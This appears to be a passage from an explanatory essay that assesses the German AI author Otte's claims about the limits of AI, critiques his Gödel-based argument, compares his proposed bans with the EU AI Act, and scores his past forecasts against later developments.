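Meanwhile he offered ChatGPT as first evidence. He argued that it works despite having learned from less data than its number of weights should require, so it might already be making marginal use of hypercomplex states. This conflicts with his view in 2020 that digital hardware cannot use such effects. Ordinary neural networks can also generalise well with more weights than training examples, and researchers can study this on any computer. A digital chip calculates each bit from earlier bits by fixed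 rules, so repeating a language model's calculation with the same inputs, random numbers and order of operations gives the same result. A contribution from a hidden store would show up as a calculation error.

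## His public case about what AI cannot do and where it should be banned

Otte has been explaining AI to the general public since May 2019, when *Künstliche Intelligenz für Dummies* first appeared. The bookseller Schweitzer quotes the news site ntv.de, which wrote that probably no other book explained AI more entertainingly or clearly. In the third edition, Otte (2026) admits that some readers found the book harder than they had hoped and tells them to skip the mathematics. The new edition also adds a chapter on language models. Schweitzer also lists his shorter introduction for lay readers, from early 2021.

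Between the editions, Otte appeared on the Karlsruhe podcast in September 2020, published *Maschinenbewusstsein* in September 2021 and lectured in Jena in December 2023. In a keynote at the University of Luxembourg, he stressed that conscious machines would still differ from people, whose consciousness depends on having a body. He also contributed an article to *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Zweig, Otte and colleagues, 2023), a journal issue from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education. According to the article's summary, AI is excellent in an artificial world of data but has glaring weaknesses in natural surroundings, because it only simulates understanding and perception.

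### Six limits of software

In the Jena slides, Otte listed six limits of software AI that he considers insurmountable:

1. It does not understand what it is doing.
2. It cannot infer all the truths in the world.
3. It cannot learn universally valid knowledge.
4. It cannot perceive anything, because perception requires consciousness.
5. It has no feelings.
6. It has no will.

The limits on inference and universal knowledge concern what a system can work out, and they apply to people too. Nobody can establish a universal law from a finite number of observations. Europeans, for example, had seen only white swans until Dutch sailors found black ones in Australia in 1697.

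Otte uses "perception" and "feeling" to refer to experience, but a car can locate a pedestrian without experiencing anything. "Understanding" can mean either an ability or an experience. Current language models understand many contracts in the sense that they can explain them, apply them to new cases and spot contradictions, but there is no agreed test for whether they are aware of the meaning.

The new edition of the "Dummies" book covers the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. In it, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook to write good answers in Chinese. Searle concluded that handling symbols by rules is not enough for understanding. But the man's answers are good, so the thought experiment gives no reason to expect a computer to fail at answering in Chinese.

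In the 2021 book, Otte wrote that software AI will never drive fully autonomously, perform surgery alone or talk with someone about a film they saw together. He gave its lack of consciousness as the main reason. The claim that AI can't do these things without consciousness is the most doubtful part of his case and the part that people can check.

### The argument from Gödel

The limit on inference comes from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Otte set out his argument in the podcast that Wendland and colleagues transcribed. In short:

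1. A computer derives conclusions from given axioms by given rules, so it can only handle what is provable.
2. Gödel proved that there are more truths than provable statements.
3. People can deal with truths that they cannot prove.
4. So people can do something that today's computers cannot.

Otte used this argument against self-awareness in present machines, but not against simple perception. He also used it against people who think the world would be better if algorithms ran it, saying they had not read Gödel.

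Gödel's theorem is about formal systems. A formal system has a precise language, axioms and rules of proof, and a computer can check whether any given proof follows the rules. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. The theorem, in the slightly stronger form that J. Barkley Rosser proved in 1936, is:

> Every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic has a statement about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove.

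Gödel gave every statement and every proof a number, which turned claims about proofs into claims about numbers. He could then build a statement G that is true exactly when a given system F has no proof of G. If F had a proof of G, F could also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that G is false, which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true.

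It looks as if people can see a truth here that F cannot reach. But they had to assume that F is consistent. All that the argument establishes is

*if F is consistent, then G is true*

and F can prove this as well. What F cannot prove is its own consistency, as Gödel also showed. A person who wants to assert G has to know from elsewhere that F is consistent, and people can be wrong about this. Gottlob Frege trusted his own system of logic until Bertrand Russell told him of a contradiction in it in 1902. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection to the argument in 1960.

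Whether a statement is provable also depends on the axioms. A Goodstein sequence starts with a whole number written in powers of 2, including the exponents. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1, the next replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, this gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it gives 4, 26, 41, 60 and then enormous numbers, but eventually falls to 0. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that the usual axioms of arithmetic are too weak to prove this. Goodstein had used stronger axioms about infinite sets. Computers can use those too, and proof-checking programs have verified his theorem.

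Another problem with Otte's claim that computers handle only what is provable is that the sentences a program prints need not be provable or even true. He said that everything on a machine is provable, because otherwise nobody could implement it. An engineer can indeed trace every step of a program, but a chatbot that gets a sum wrong has still followed those steps. A learning program that guesses and corrects its mistakes is not confined to the theorems of one consistent system, so we cannot use Gödel's theorem to work out which truths it will miss. Alan Turing made the point in 1947: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent."

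The physicist Roger Penrose, whom Otte names as an influence, gives a more careful version of the argument. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he set aside mathematicians' mistakes and considered only what they can establish beyond doubt. Suppose a system F captures everything that a mathematician can establish this way, and she knows it does. She trusts her own proofs, so she trusts F and accepts its Gödel sentence, G. But F cannot prove G, so F does not capture everything she can establish. Penrose also pointed out that a learning program, together with its learning rules, is still one fixed program, so the argument applies to it too. Gödel was inclined to think that the mind surpasses every machine, though he didn't think his theorem alone proved it.

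Penrose's argument gives good reason to think that a mathematician could not know for certain which consistent program she was, but she might still be one without knowing it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that the trouble comes from her certainty that her own reasoning is sound, which leads to a contradiction even if she isn't a machine. Most logicians reject Penrose's conclusion. It would also be awkward for Otte, who wants to use quantum computers, because an ordinary computer can simulate those, however slowly, and so Gödel's theorem limits both equally.

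Otte gives a newer version of the argument in the 2026 edition of *Künstliche Intelligenz für Dummies*. He writes that algorithmic AI can never overcome certain problems of second-order predicate logic on its own and is therefore unsuitable in principle for fully autonomous driving and automated court rulings. Second-order logic allows statements about all properties of things, as well as about all things. No program can list every valid statement in this logic, but a driver who has about a second to judge whether a cyclist is going to turn doesn't need such a list. A general limit also doesn't rule out success in the cases that matter. For example, no program can determine for every other program whether it will ever stop, but engineers often prove this for the programs they use.

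### Where Otte would ban AI

Otte concluded from Gödel that only people should make decisions about people. In the podcast he rejected as inhuman any algorithm that decides whether someone goes to prison or gets an operation. Software that predicts crimes alarmed him. He said the public cannot debate the mathematics but has a right to choose the fields in which companies may use AI. He saw nothing wrong with better cars or robots that help old people, even if they had traces of consciousness, but he objected to combat robots.

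Gödel's theorem doesn't support this policy. It concerns unprovable truths about whole numbers, and a judge isn't looking for those when setting a sentence. If the theorem did disqualify algorithms from judging, it would seem to disqualify them from controlling pacemakers too.

The computer scientist Katharina Zweig offered a better criterion in the opening essay of the journal issue by her and her colleagues. She argued that people should rely on a machine's decisions only where they can check how good the decisions are. Nobody can do that properly for one-off political decisions, such as pandemic lockdowns. A similar problem arises when a court jails a man because software rates him as dangerous, since nobody finds out whether he would have reoffended. He also needs reasons he can contest and somebody responsible for mistakes.

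In the 2021 book, Otte warned that large technology companies benefit when people believe that AI has a mind of its own. He argued that a court can hold a carmaker liable for a fatal accident today, but that this would be harder if the company could blame the AI.

A blanket ban is less convincing for surgery. Eurotransplant, which allocates donor organs in Germany and seven other countries, ranks kidney patients by a points formula that includes waiting time and tissue match. Doctors can decline an offer, but the formula largely determines who gets the operation. Fixed rules can also protect patients from favouritism. In the German transplant scandal of 2012, doctors had falsified data to move their patients up the liver waiting list.

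The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, agrees with Otte on some uses and is more permissive on others:

| Use | Otte's view in 2020 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting crimes | Must not happen | Bans predictions about a person that rest only on profiling or personality traits |
| Court decisions | People only | Allows AI as an aid, under strict duties; the judge should make the final decision |
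| Decisions about operations | People only | No general ban; strict duties for many medical systems and for emergency triage |
| Banking and insurance | No uses that could harm citizens | Strict duties for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance |
| Combat robots | The public should decide | Does not cover purely military systems |

The bans have applied since February 2025. The strict duties, which include risk management and human oversight, were originally due to start in August 2026 for most of these uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as courts and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in medical devices.

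Otte also said that Europe should make laws for its own territory and not act as the world's policeman. The Act mostly does this, binding foreign companies only if they supply the EU market or if people in the EU use their systems' output. But it doesn't stop European companies from exporting systems that it bans at home. That is hard to reconcile with Otte's statement, in the same answer, that everyone is responsible for the indirect effects of their actions as well as the direct ones.

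### Machines with living cells

Otte's gravest warning is about connecting machines to living cells. In the 2021 book he called the risks of neuromorphic machines manageable, but wrote that linking machines to human cells, especially brain cells, could be the worst thing AI researchers ever do to society. Campus Verlag put this warning in its press release, and Otte repeated it more briefly in Jena. The warning follows from his theory that a machine without living tissue can at most perceive, so adding such tissue would be the way to give it feelings and a will.

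Simple systems of this kind exist. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs and its partners reported that about 800,000 living neurons on a chip had learned to play the video game Pong, though badly. In 2025 the company began selling a computer that contains human neurons. Such tissue might one day suffer, which is a good reason for caution even for someone who rejects Otte's physics. But his definition is too broad for a ban, because cochlear implants also connect a machine to human nerve cells, and they have given more than a million people some hearing.

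### How the forecasts turned out

| Year | Otte's forecast or assessment | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | First "consciousness artefacts" in neuromorphic computers within two or three years | Failed |
| 2020 | A machine equal to people in 200 to 300 years, or never | Open, but far too slow for many abilities |
| 2020 | No full autonomy for cars with digital technology | Wrong within mapped areas, open for all roads |
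| 2021 | AI development has stalled | Wrong |
| 2023 | AI is worse than people at inventing and at nearly all everyday tasks | Still largely right for housework, out of date for conversation and mathematics |

Only the forecast about consciousness artefacts concerns consciousness alone. In 2020, Otte expected them by 2023, if not from his own group then from colleagues in the United States or China. In *Einführung in die Thematik*, the opening chapter of the new "Dummies" edition, Otte (2026) writes that nobody has yet built a system that demonstrably has any consciousness. He now says that a rudimentary form might be possible "in the next years".

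The forecast of 200 to 300 years mixes consciousness with ability. In the 2026 chapter, Otte expects an AI with humanlike consciousness and will to take decades or even centuries, which nobody can refute today. But in 2020 he said that no machine would match human performance for generations. The research group METR found that the best models of early 2025 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about an hour (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). Most of these were software tasks, but the length of task that models could complete at that success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that pace merely continued, they would manage tasks that take a person a working month by about 2029.

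In his study for the carmaker, Otte also wrote that its cars would never be fully autonomous with digital technology. By April 2025 Waymo was selling more than 250,000 driverless rides a week, and in November 2025 it started taking passengers on motorways. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. In 2021 Otte made a more precise forecast that could still come true: no production car would drive itself through unfamiliar terrain within ten years. His newer claim that software is unsuitable in principle is much stronger, and Waymo's taxis are evidence against it.

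The cover text of Otte's 2021 book stated that AI development had stalled, citing the lack of fully autonomous cars and power plants and of trusted robot surgeons. ChatGPT came out 14 months later. In the book itself, Otte wrote more cautiously that progress required more and more effort. He was right about that, since companies now spend billions on training models, but the effort produced far more than he expected. Robot surgery has also advanced. In 2025 a robot from Johns Hopkins University carried out a long stage of gallbladder removal on eight pig organs without human help, although this is still far from operating alone on patients.

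In 2023 Otte listed driving, supermarket shopping, clearing tables, small talk and discussing films as everyday things that AI does worse than people. He also listed creativity and invention. Chatbots could already discuss films well then. In the 2021 book he had defined real creativity as entering completely new territory instead of recombining what is known. Two results in mathematics from 2025 are evidence against him. In May Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs and keep improving them. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Two months later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each wrote correct proofs for five of the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils.

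AlphaEvolve needs a program that scores every attempt automatically. A new drug or machine takes far longer to test, so success in mathematics doesn't prove that AI can invent equally well in every field.

Otte's scepticism has held up best for physical work in unfamiliar places. Mercedes-Benz has been testing humanoid robots in its factories, but a production line is far more predictable than a kitchen the robot has never been in. When 1X began taking orders for its household robot NEO in October 2025, it planned for human operators to guide the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned.
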